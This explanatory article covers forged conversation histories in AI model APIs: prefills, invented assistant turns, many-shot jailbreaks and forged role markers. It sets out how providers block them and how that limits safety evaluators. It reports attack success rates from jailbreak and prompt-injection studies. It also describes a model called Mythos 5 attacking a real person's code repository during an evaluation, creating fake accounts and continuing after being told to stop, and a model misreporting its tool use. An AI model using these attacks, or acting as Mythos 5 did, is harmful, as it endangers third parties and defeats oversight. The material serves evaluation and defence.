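# How protecting conversation history in AI model APIs limits what outside evaluators can test

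## What is a forged conversation history, and why do evaluators use one?

A forged conversation history is a conversation that a client sends to a language model with at least one assistant turn that the model did not write in that conversation. Forging a history is not necessarily malicious. Software developers write assistant turns to control the format of an answer, though attackers also write them to get around a model's safety training. Safety evaluators, who test how models behave before and after release, write them to see what a model does in situations it would seldom reach by itself.

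Most of the leading models are closed. The developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers, and everyone else uses the model through an API, an interface that receives requests from customers' programs over the internet. An outside evaluator can therefore forge only what the API accepts, and providers of closed models now accept less than they used to.

### The client keeps the conversation

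A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next. A chat feels continuous because the client, the customer's program, stores the exchange and resends all of it with every new message. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the company's Claude models.

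The client sends the conversation history as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's instructions, a user message holds what the person typed, an assistant message holds the model's reply, and a tool message holds the output of a program the model called. The provider's servers use a fixed format, called the chat template, to turn the list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. If the messages are plain text, the assistant role shows only how the client labeled a message and doesn't prove that the model wrote it.

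OpenAI's *Conversation state* includes a knock-knock joke written as a list of three messages: the user says "knock knock.", the assistant asks who is there, and the user answers "Orange." A developer who sends this list as a first request has written the assistant's message themselves. The model hasn't produced anything yet, but its input shows it already taking part in the joke, and the obvious next line is "Orange who?" If the developer had written a rude refusal as the assistant's message instead, the model would be continuing a conversation in which it had apparently just been rude. Anthropic tells its customers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that they can write them themselves.

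Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI has a stored conversation object and a parameter that lets a new request refer to an earlier response. Anthropic has a beta feature called message threads, in which the client sends only the new messages and the thread expires five minutes after the last request. These features are optional so far, so a client can still send the full list of messages and alter it. That would change only if the provider accepted no history except its own copy.

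### Prefills, invented turns, replays and edited reasoning

Researchers use "prefill" loosely. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to almost any assistant text that an experimenter has inserted or changed. Anthropic's documentation uses it only for text that the client writes in an assistant message at the end of the message list. The stricter definition is more useful here because an API can reject an unfinished last message and still accept invented messages earlier in the list.

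A prefill is the opening of a reply, supplied by the client for the model to continue. Anthropic's example, which runs on the older Claude Opus 4.5, asks for the Latin word for ant and offers three lettered options. The client supplies the answer up to and including the bracket before the letter, and limits the model to one token. The model writes "C". In an earlier guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the prefill constrains the model a little more. It answers a question about favourite colours by disclaiming any favourite, then settles on green and stops at the word "because", leaving the model to give only the reasons.

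A fabricated past assistant turn is a complete message, followed by another user or tool message. Because the model then starts a new turn, it is under no grammatical pressure to continue the earlier text and can contradict what it apparently said. Wang and colleagues built such turns from harmless preferences. They first established which of two options a model reliably chose, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted an assistant answer favouring blockbusters and had the user ask for one final choice. In their published example, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to indie games.

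To replay a transcript, an evaluator takes a real conversation from another session, often with another model, and gives it to the model under test as if it were that model's own past. Every sentence may be real, but the history still counts as forged because the tested model did not write the assistant turns. Evaluators can also edit a replay, which makes it partly fabricated.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator may want to change that reasoning while leaving the question alone. Wang and colleagues supplied reasoning that favoured the option the model did not prefer, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model continue from there. Some closed models do not accept supplied reasoning, so the team imitated it by placing an open block of "thinking" in the visible reply. They concede that this is not equivalent to the model's hidden reasoning. The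 edited-reasoning results for closed models therefore come partly from this imitation.

The many-shot prompt relies on a large number of examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes it as a made-up dialogue, placed before the real question, in which an assistant readily answers a long series of harmful requests. (A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent.) The method exploits in-context learning, the tendency of large models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt and continue it. Researchers still dispute the mechanism, though *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples as affecting the model somewhat like a small amount of extra training.

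As the number of examples, or shots, increases, the harmful reply becomes more probable in a regular way. Let L(n) be the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply after n shots, which falls as the reply becomes more probable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated an earlier finding that L(n) follows a power law, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights. Under a simple power law, each doubling of n cuts L by about the same proportion. An evaluator can therefore fit the curve on short prompts and estimate the effect of longer ones, including prompts too long for the model's current context window, the most text it can read at once.

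A client can send the invented exchanges as separate user and assistant messages or write them all inside one user message. Only the first is a forged history in the strict sense, and the difference matters for any defence that checks message roles.

### What an evaluator gains

A continuation test starts a model partway through a prepared transcript and scores what it does next. Evaluators use these tests mainly because they are more efficient than full runs. Suppose a behaviour appears only after several hours of work on a hard task, and then only in a few runs out of a thousand. An evaluator who starts from the beginning has to run the model for hours each time and mostly records nothing, whereas starting at the critical moment produces a relevant observation in every run.

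In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model submitted a malicious code change to the person's repository and created fake accounts to press for its approval. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in condensed and edited form to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. They took the transcript up to just before the code change and condensed it with the same summarising step that the original evaluation had used to save space. They then added evidence to the summary that the repository's maintainer was a real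 human outside the exercise. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the tool outputs so that nothing touched the real internet.

The team also used branching, which means running several different continuations from the same point in one conversation. On one branch, Mythos 5 resumed its task. On another, it answered direct questions about whether the maintainer was real and in scope. After about four added pieces of evidence, on average, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. On the branch where it resumed its task, it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence in the summary. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Because the branches share a history, a difference in what the model had been told cannot explain the gap between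 its answers and its actions. The team could not have established this from the original transcript alone.

Branching does not always involve forgery. If the model wrote all the turns attributed to it before the fork, each branch continues a real conversation. Auditing tools such as Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) let an automated tester branch this way by rolling a conversation back. The AISI experiment needed forgery because it investigated a past that had not happened.

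A fixed history also lets evaluators compare models. Without one, two models will approach a long task differently and soon face different situations, so one may misbehave more only because it had more opportunities. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the experiment on seven models, and six frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

OpenAI uses the same idea on a much larger scale to predict how a new model will behave once released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw a conversation at random from the traffic of a model already in use, cut it off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. The share of replies that show a given type of misbehaviour is the forecast of the rate that users will meet after release. The study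 covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series. Among types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 cases of 13, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The forecast was far too low for at least one type, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the true figure was 35.2.

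Replayed traffic contains only what users happened to do. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. To test for rarer behaviours, an evaluator has to write a conversation history or, as AISI did, take one from an incident.

The rarest states are those in which the model is already doing something seriously wrong. Evaluators can test these with what Wang and colleagues call misalignment-continuation evaluations, which give the model a transcript in which the assistant has begun an egregious act and record whether the model continues. The results show how likely the model is to continue misconduct once it has started, but they don't measure how often misconduct starts. The likelihood of continuing matters because models increasingly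 work for long periods with little supervision. A model that rarely starts misconduct but never stops once it has started poses a different risk from one that often starts but corrects itself, and ordinary testing would need a great many runs to tell them apart.

Tests with forged histories assume that a model responds to words it did not write as it would to its own, and this assumption may be wrong. The inserted text may be in the wrong style or express a view the model does not hold, and Wang and colleagues found that several frontier models can tell inserted turns from their own more often than chance. A model that notices may stop misbehaving for that reason alone, and the evaluator will then record better conduct than the model would show in use. How much this matters seems to depend on the kind of forgery. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations begun by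 GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations it had begun itself. The borrowed openings changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and most of the calculator-hacking error came from the testing environment instead. But those were everyday chats begun by a closely related model. Nobody has a comparable figure for invented misconduct, because the comparison would need genuine transcripts of the same model behaving egregiously, which are hard to obtain.

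### Three levels of access

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on the interface. An evaluator with only API access, like any paying customer, can send whatever message list the provider accepts and read whatever the provider returns. For the model's reasoning, that is usually an encrypted record or a summary. Wang and colleagues could study only models whose APIs accepted inserted assistant text. They found 22 through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, and kept 8 after dropping those with too few stable preferences. Missing reasoning may also make evaluations less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed public chat logs and, to imitate an outsider's position, hid the model's reasoning from the program that graded the replies. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically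 significant.

An evaluator who has a model's weights can run the model directly and choose every token in its input, including the markers that show who is speaking and the reasoning before an answer. There is no server in between that can refuse the request. The evaluator can also see the probability the model assigns to a reply the evaluator has written, which is how evaluators measure L(n) in the many-shot case. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers publish the weights. Developers of closed models can always do it with their own models, and they do run these tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report issued with that model in 2025, has a section on its susceptibility to jailbreaks and prefills.

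Privileged access lies between the two. The provider keeps the weights but gives chosen testers an interface or settings that the public does not get. In the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI read the full reasoning of every model it analysed and ran them all without the cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. It has also received models early. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research.

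The provider can end this arrangement whenever it wishes. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. The British government replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others, and AISI later ran Mythos 5.1, among other models, from the incident transcript.

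## Which APIs still let a client write the start of the model's reply?

A prefill is the easiest kind of forged history for a server to recognise, because the message list ends with an assistant message instead of a user or tool message. Anthropic rejects prefills on every model it has released since February 2026. DeepSeek's chat models continue a prefill, but OpenAI's do not. Google allows prefills on some of its endpoints (the web addresses that accept requests) but not on others.

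### Why a fixed opening changes the rest of the reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the server draws one and adds it to the text. If x is the conversation and y1 to yn are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y1, …, yn | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

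A client that prefills the first k tokens removes the first k factors from this product. The model did not generate those tokens, but they still affect the probability of every later token.

Writing the start of the reply, or prefilling, matters most for requests that a model would normally refuse, because a refusal usually comes in the first few words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts a compliant answer to a certain harmful request once in 1,000 attempts and finishes 8 in 10 of the answers it starts. Ordinary users then get the harmful answer in 0.08% of attempts, while a client who prefills the compliant opening gets it in 80%. Ordinary testing would make this model look very safe because it measures only the product of the two probabilities. A prefill test lets evaluators measure the chance of finishing separately, which they want to know because attackers benefit when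 it is high.

Where the supplied text stops also seems to matter. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, argue that after a complete sentence many next tokens are plausible, including the first words of a refusal, whereas a phrase that breaks off halfway leaves few natural continuations, most of them compliant. They offer this to explain their results but did not measure the probabilities. They also cite a compatible explanation from a 2025 paper by Yiwei Wang, Muhao Chen and colleagues, which attributes the effect to attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next. In the models that paper studied, the supplied opening received higher attention weights in every layer but the first.

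### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic used to recommend this technique, called prefill. In *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, the company suggested it for steering an answer, fixing its format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. In one example, the client asks for a product's details as JSON, a data format that programs can read. The client starts the reply with only the opening brace, and Claude completes the record. Anthropic extended prefill to requests with tools in January 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A later version of the guide said that prefill did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

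Anthropic began withdrawing this option with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a request to any Claude 4.6 or later model, or to Claude Mythos Preview, fails with a 400 error (invalid request) if it ends with a partial assistant message. One customer whose requests kept failing posted the error text on a Google developer forum, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The text ends with "The conversation must end with a user message."

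Some older models still accept prefills, but their number is shrinking. By November 2026, the only models on Anthropic's public API that still did were from the 4.5 generation. Sonnet 4.5 was scheduled for retirement on November 30, which would leave Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The newest small model, Haiku 5.5, came out in October without prefill. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4.1, which helps with historical comparisons but not with tests of current models.

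Anthropic's published reason is that models have become better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it." Anthropic does not mention safety in this explanation, but it acknowledges that customers used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals and says that Claude now refuses more appropriately.

A security motive is still plausible. The system cards for Claude Opus 4 and, as Brůna and colleagues note, Sonnet 4.5 include measurements of how easily prefills steered the models. A company that tracks a weakness across releases has a reason to remove the feature that exposes it. The conflict with extended thinking may also have contributed, because a reply that must begin with reasoning has no obvious place for a client's opening words. But that conflict cannot have forced the February change. Opus 4.6 leaves thinking off unless the client requests it, according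 to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, so prefill could have remained available when thinking was off.

The suggested replacements cover most of what developers did with prefills. Developers who need a fixed format can use structured outputs, which force the reply to match a schema the client supplies. That feature left beta on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 was released. To suppress an introductory sentence, developers now write an instruction in the system prompt. For replies that break off, Anthropic recommends quoting the unfinished text in a new user message and asking the model to continue.

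Quoting the partial reply in a user message works for a developer who wants to resume an interrupted response, but it changes the experiment for an evaluator. The model treats the quoted words as the user's account of what it said, and it starts a new reply in which it can reject them. To test whether a model will finish a harmful sentence it has already begun, an evaluator needs to put the start of that sentence in the model's reply itself.

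Some software makes this substitution automatically. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces a fix in the company's toolkit for building AI agents. When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the chosen Claude model does not accept prefills, the toolkit now adds a user message at the end. The fix also covers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where the same restriction applies. Most customers will welcome this, but an evaluator who ran an old prefill test through such a toolkit would get no error and might not notice that the test had changed. The supplied opening would now be a completed past turn instead of the start of the model's reply, and that change alone could lower the rate of harmful replies.

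### Support at other providers

Brůna and colleagues' comparison of endpoints, compiled for their study, is the best starting point for the other companies. It describes the services as they were when the team ran its tests. The team reported its findings to the affected providers on 20 May 2026, so some may have changed their services since. The evidence for Mistral, a French developer, is thinner. It comes from LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a software library that gives programmers one interface to many companies' models.

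| Provider and models | Does the model continue a reply that the client has begun? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 generation | Yes, with extended thinking off | Anthropic; Brůna and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No, the request returns an error | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, both main text endpoints | No, the model begins a new reply | Brůna and colleagues, without a test |
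| Google, Gemini 3 | Depends on the endpoint | Brůna and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes, and the client can also supply the reasoning | Brůna and colleagues, who tested V4 Flash |
| Mistral | Yes | LiteLLM only |

Anthropic's own documentation supports both Claude rows. The Mistral row has the weakest support because it relies on LiteLLM's list, which covers companies rather than individual models. That list includes Anthropic, whose newer models don't accept prefills, so it may also be out of date for Mistral.

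In the OpenAI row, Brůna and colleagues write that OpenAI's endpoints "ignore any supplied assistant turn." This can be true only of an assistant message in last place. OpenAI's own knock-knock example has an assistant message in the middle, typed by the developer, and works only if the model reads it, so some forged histories are possible at OpenAI. The team's definition of "prefill" in the comparison supports this reading, since it means that the model continues from text the client supplied.

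Even for a last message, "ignore" could mean two things. The server might delete the text, or it might pass the text to the model as a finished message and have the model write another one after it. In the second case, the supplied words would still influence the reply, but less strongly. Brůna and colleagues ran no OpenAI model, so their study cannot show which of these happens at OpenAI. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing* confirms only that the newer chat models do not support continuing from a supplied opening. In another thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a developer who wanted to add a few characters to a half-finished answer asked whether the model would continue from them or start again from the last user message. An evaluator planning such a test at OpenAI would have to find out by experiment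 how the supplied text is handled.

Google's row shows that a provider's rules can differ between endpoints. Large companies often run several, some to support software written for a competitor's API, and each has its own rules about what a message list may contain. Banning clients from writing the start of a reply at one endpoint therefore protects only the customers who use that endpoint and the models it serves.

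Endpoints can also differ in whether they let a client write complete past assistant turns. OpenAI's former Assistants API kept the conversation on the company's servers. In the thread *Unable to create messages as “assistant” role in assistant api*, hjk.arab47 reported that developers could at one stage add user messages but not assistant messages. In a similar thread, *Can't add "assistant" role message in assistant api*, a developer complained that they could not bring over the sample conversation that had worked on the ordinary chat endpoint. A client cannot insert forged assistant turns through an API with this restriction.

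### The same prefills on three models

The effect of a prefill that the API accepts varies greatly between models. Brůna and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and sent each to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 under six conditions. They supplied no opening, the same opening for every request, or an opening written to fit the request, each with or without supplied reasoning in favour of complying, for a total of 1,800 cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash also acted as the judge. It assessed only the text that the tested model had added, and counted a success if that text was sufficiently harmful, even if the model then broke off. One of the researchers scored 100 cases by hand and agreed with the judge in 92.

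With no supplied text, the models refused almost every request. Gemini answered one, and DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. The fixed opening raised the success rate to 78% on Gemini and 19% on DeepSeek, and the fitted opening raised it to 83% on Gemini and 56% on DeepSeek. On Claude Haiku 4.5, each opening worked in 1% of cases.

Supplied reasoning had no effect by itself, with success rates of 1% on Gemini and 0% on the others. Adding it to the fixed opening raised the rate from 19% to 65% on DeepSeek and from 78% to 99% on Gemini, while Claude's stayed at 1% or below. The Gemini and Claude APIs do not accept reasoning from a client, so the team imitated it with text in the visible reply, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of prefill awareness. On those two models, the "reasoning only" condition was therefore also a prefill, but it ended with a complete sentence. Its failure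 fits the idea that a prefill's effect comes mostly from the unfinished phrase, though text presented as reasoning may also influence the model less than the start of an answer does.

With the fixed opening, 22% of DeepSeek's replies began to give harmful content and then stopped before finishing. Brůna and colleagues suggest that a reasoning step may help a model correct itself after a bad start, and they point out that DeepSeek held up better than Gemini. But the two models differ in training, size and the filters around them, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

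The result for Claude also needs caution. One success in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. AdvBench dates from 2023, so developers have had ample time to train their models against similar requests. The comparison is also partly between services rather than just models, because customers cannot turn off Claude's safety measures, while Google leaves Gemini 3's adjustable filters off by default. Brůna and colleagues think Claude's resistance may come from prefill awareness, but their experiment did not test this. A model can refuse to continue a harmful sentence without noticing that someone else began it.

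The gap between 1% and 83% is far too large for these reservations to explain. A prefill is dangerous only when the interface accepts it and the model goes along with it, and either condition can fail without the other. Haiku 4.5's interface accepted every opening, but the model almost never went on to produce the harmful content. Gemini completed most of the openings that an endpoint accepted.

This weakens the security case for removing prefill from a model that already resists it, but doesn't eliminate it, because the study tried only two simple kinds of opening and a determined attacker would try many more. A ban also works against openings nobody has thought of yet, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the model would have resisted without it. Brůna and colleagues could measure Haiku 4.5 because it still accepted prefills. On Haiku 5.5, most of their conditions would produce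 an error instead of data.

### What a prefill ban leaves open

A ban on prefills covers only the last message. Anthropic says assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation are unaffected, and the only requirement in the error text quoted above is that a user message come last. A client can therefore still invent complete past assistant turns.

Many continuation tests still work under these terms. Wang and colleagues' preference test needs no prefill, and neither does a many-shot prompt or a replayed conversation that the model continues after a user's question. Tests fail if they require the model to continue from the middle of its own turn, such as after half a harmful sentence or an unfinished line of reasoning.

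Without prefill, evaluators can still write the model's past turns, but this is a weaker method because the model can go back on them, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the preference test. For some purposes a past turn is more realistic than a prefill, since a model at work usually sees its earlier actions as completed steps. But if the model changes course, the evaluator cannot tell how it would have behaved halfway through a step. On the newest Claude models, separate checks on thinking blocks also restrict changes to earlier turns.

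### Turning off thinking and forcing a tool call

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, also lacks two settings that used to let a client influence how a reply began without writing any of it. One turned off thinking, so the model answered straight away. The other made the model call a tool, either any tool or one the client chose, instead of replying in text. Both now return an error, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

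A forced tool call is like a prefill in that the client decides what kind of reply the model will give. According to Anthropic, on models that allow forced tool calls, the reply starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block. The model therefore fills in the details of the call without reasoning first.

The options to turn off thinking and to force a tool call are disappearing at different speeds. Thinking was compulsory on Claude Fable 5 by June 2026. In July, Opus 5 let customers turn it off only at the "high" effort level or below (effort controls how much the model thinks). Haiku 5.5 has the same rule. Sonnet 5.5 rejects the old setting but has a new one that turns off thinking before the reply. Forced tool calls became unavailable first on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and then on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 within the month.

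Anthropic announced the changes to Opus 5.5 without giving a reason. The change to thinking may have an ordinary engineering reason. With thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally wrote a tool call into its visible text, and the call never ran. Anthropic advises customers with this problem to turn thinking back on.

Safety testers had to turn off extended thinking to run prefill tests on Claude, because the two features did not work together. Every published prefill result for a Claude model with an extended-thinking mode therefore comes from the model answering with that mode off, and may not hold when the model reasons first.

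Testers also ran the same attack with thinking on and off to see whether reasoning protects a model. HackerNoon reports that Anthropic did this on Opus 4.6 with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads while doing a job. In one set of coding attacks, none succeeded, even with extended thinking off. On some other benchmarks, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Because one would have expected thinking to lower the success rate, the comparison is worth repeating on each new model.

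An outsider cannot repeat this test on Opus 5.5. The closest substitute is to compare low effort with high effort, which shows the effect of more or less thinking but not of no thinking. Some replies may still come back without a thinking block because the model skips thinking on requests it judges simple, but that selection makes them a poor control group.

It is harder to name a published safety test that relied on forced tool calls. Their most likely use is to separate whether an agent would act from what it would do if it did. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what amount a model would enter in a payment tool after reading a fraudulent invoice. With a forced call, every run produces an amount. Without one, the model may reply in text that the invoice looks suspicious. That is useful to know, but it leaves the evaluator with fewer amounts to study, all from runs in which the model was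 willing to pay.

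## How are the markers of who is speaking protected?

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so the chat template has to mark where each speaker starts and stops. A client who could write those markers into a message could invent turns for any role, even on an API that accepts only user messages. Whoever runs the model therefore has reason to stop clients from inserting them. This blocks some attacks but barely limits an evaluator who can already label a message as the assistant's.

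### One exchange as messages, text and tokens

OpenAI has published a chat format called Harmony for gpt-oss, its family of models with public weights. In an example from the Harmony guide, a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the assistant answers "2 + 2 = 4." and the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?" A client stores this conversation as a list of three messages, labelled user, assistant and user.

The template turns the list into a single text. Each message opens with a start marker and a header that names the role. A message marker separates the header from the message's content, and an end marker closes the message. The assistant's header also names a channel: "final" for answers meant for the user, "analysis" for reasoning, and "commentary" for most calls to developers' tools. The model's reasoning about 2 + 2 is normally left out once the model has answered. After the question about 9 / 2,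 the template ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes from there.

The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, then replaces all of this with numbers. The start marker is 200006, the message marker is 200008 and the end marker is 200007. These numbers are reserved, so no ordinary word has them. OpenAI lists the model's first reply, including its reasoning, as 36 tokens, seven of them reserved. The digit 2 is an ordinary token, number 17 wherever it appears. The word "assistant" is also an ordinary token, and it names a role only because it follows a start marker.

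ChatML, OpenAI's older format, uses one reserved token to open a turn and another to close it. The role's name comes right after the opening token. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tokens. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, still uses the same opening token.

### When typed characters become a marker

Suppose a user debugging a chat program pastes in text that contains the ChatML opening marker. Qwen3's tokenizer can encode the marker's twelve characters as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both encodings convert back into the same text, so the request and the server's logs look the same either way. But only the reserved token signals the start of a new turn to the model.

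Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this choice matters. They gave models simulated jobs that involved tools, and hid a forged turn in one tool's output telling the model to call a different tool of the attacker's choosing. The forged markers were reserved tokens in one version and ordinary tokens in the other. Ordinary encoding takes more tokens, so the team also broke up some harmless words in the first version until the counts matched. Their measure was

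Δ = success rate with reserved tokens − success rate with ordinary tokens

On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that called a harmful tool succeeded in 98% of 400 cases with reserved tokens and 40% with ordinary ones, a gap of 58 percentage points. Across two types of attack, the gap ranged from 39 to 66 points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3-8B it was at most 8 points, apparently because that model could infer from the text that a new turn was intended. When the team suppressed Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the gap rose to 50 points.

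Each token enters a model as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the effect of forged markers seems to come from these vectors. Zhan and colleagues kept the forged markers on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B but replaced their vectors with that of another reserved token, and the attack worked about as well as before. They also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three, the tuned version gave more weight to reserved markers. During that training, reserved markers occur only where a turn begins or ends, so a model could easily learn to treat them as reliable signs of a turn boundary.

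### Building, encoding and cleaning the input

The most basic protection is for the server to build the template itself, so the client never handles the markers. OpenAI tells people who use gpt-oss through an API that they don't need to worry about the Harmony format. This isn't enough if the server then runs the same tokenizer over both its own markers and the user's words. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models, and all of them turned a typed marker into the reserved token by default.

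So the server has to encode message text separately. If C is the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, and E(t) is the set of tokens that the encoder makes from a text t, nobody can forge a marker by typing it as long as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The usual advice is to switch on an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers in Yang and colleagues' audit still failed, because the option covers only tokens that the model's developer has flagged as special. Developers often don't flag the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The gap matters because tool results are where agents read text written by strangers.

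Yang and colleagues' own method meets the condition fully. A tokenizer normally checks text against a table of markers before it breaks up the rest. The method empties that table for message text and has the template insert reserved tokens by number. Prompts that contain no markers are tokenized exactly as before. Of the 16,415 variations on the marker strings that the team tried, 27.3% produced a reserved token without a defence, and none did with the method.

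A server can instead clean the text before encoding it, by deleting the marker strings, masking them with a placeholder or escaping them, which here means swapping in similar-looking characters. Cleaning damages messages that legitimately contain markers. To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which a model had to copy, identify, count or redact markers in text. They also attacked five models under each defence.

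| Treatment of typed markers | Accuracy on the marker tasks | Forged user turn succeeds | Forged tool result succeeds | Misspelled marker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 33.1% | 93.0% |
| Delete | 2.2% | 74.6% | 34.0% | 93.0% |
| Mask | 23.0% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 93.0% |
| Escape | 24.1% | 94.7% | 23.8% | 93.0% |
| Separate encoder | 59.9% | 92.8% | 7.4% | 93.0% |

Deleting the markers worked best against forged user turns, because it removes the visible text as well as the token. The separate encoder worked much better than deletion against forged tool results, though only two of the models had a tool role. But the encoder raised the success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the models could still read the marker's text. No treatment affected misspelled markers, which never produce a reserved token.

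These figures make the reserved token look far less important than Zhan and colleagues found it to be, partly because the models in this test were easy to fool. Their system message described only the task, and a hidden instruction with no marker already succeeded 62% of the time. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's text as data, the unmarked instruction worked only 4.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, while a forged turn still worked 98.3% of the time. Without the reserved tokens, the forged turn worked 50.0% of the time. Careful encoding therefore seems to matter most when the rest of the prompt is well defended.

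A hosted service can also refuse any message that contains a marker string. Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, has a setting for this.

Some research designs go further and mark the source of every token inside the model. They give instructions and data different input vectors, so identifying who is speaking doesn't depend on a marker at the edge of the turn. A user who can send only text cannot write such a mark. On released models of this type, Yang and colleagues found that their encoder gave no further improvement, but the special training had lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points.

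### How much models rely on the template

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024. When they removed every template marker, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 50% of harmful requests, compared with none under the normal template. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. The results showed that a model could learn to refuse mainly within the format it was trained on, but these models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

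Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, studied forged templates inside tool results. On six public-weight models, wrapping a malicious instruction in the model's own template raised the attack's average success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent, two standard sets of agent tasks. Qwen3's template also worked on the closed models GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are secret, and raised their average on InjecAgent from 4.4% to 29.6%. Chang and colleagues infer that closed templates resemble public ones. Another possible explanation is that text with roughly the right shape is sometimes enough, since the attack still beat a plain injection after the team randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters. A filter that looks for exact strings will therefore miss some forgeries.

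In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models judge who is speaking mainly by style. To test this, they put the same web text inside the tags of five different roles and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which tags surrounded the text. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. For the passages of reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text.

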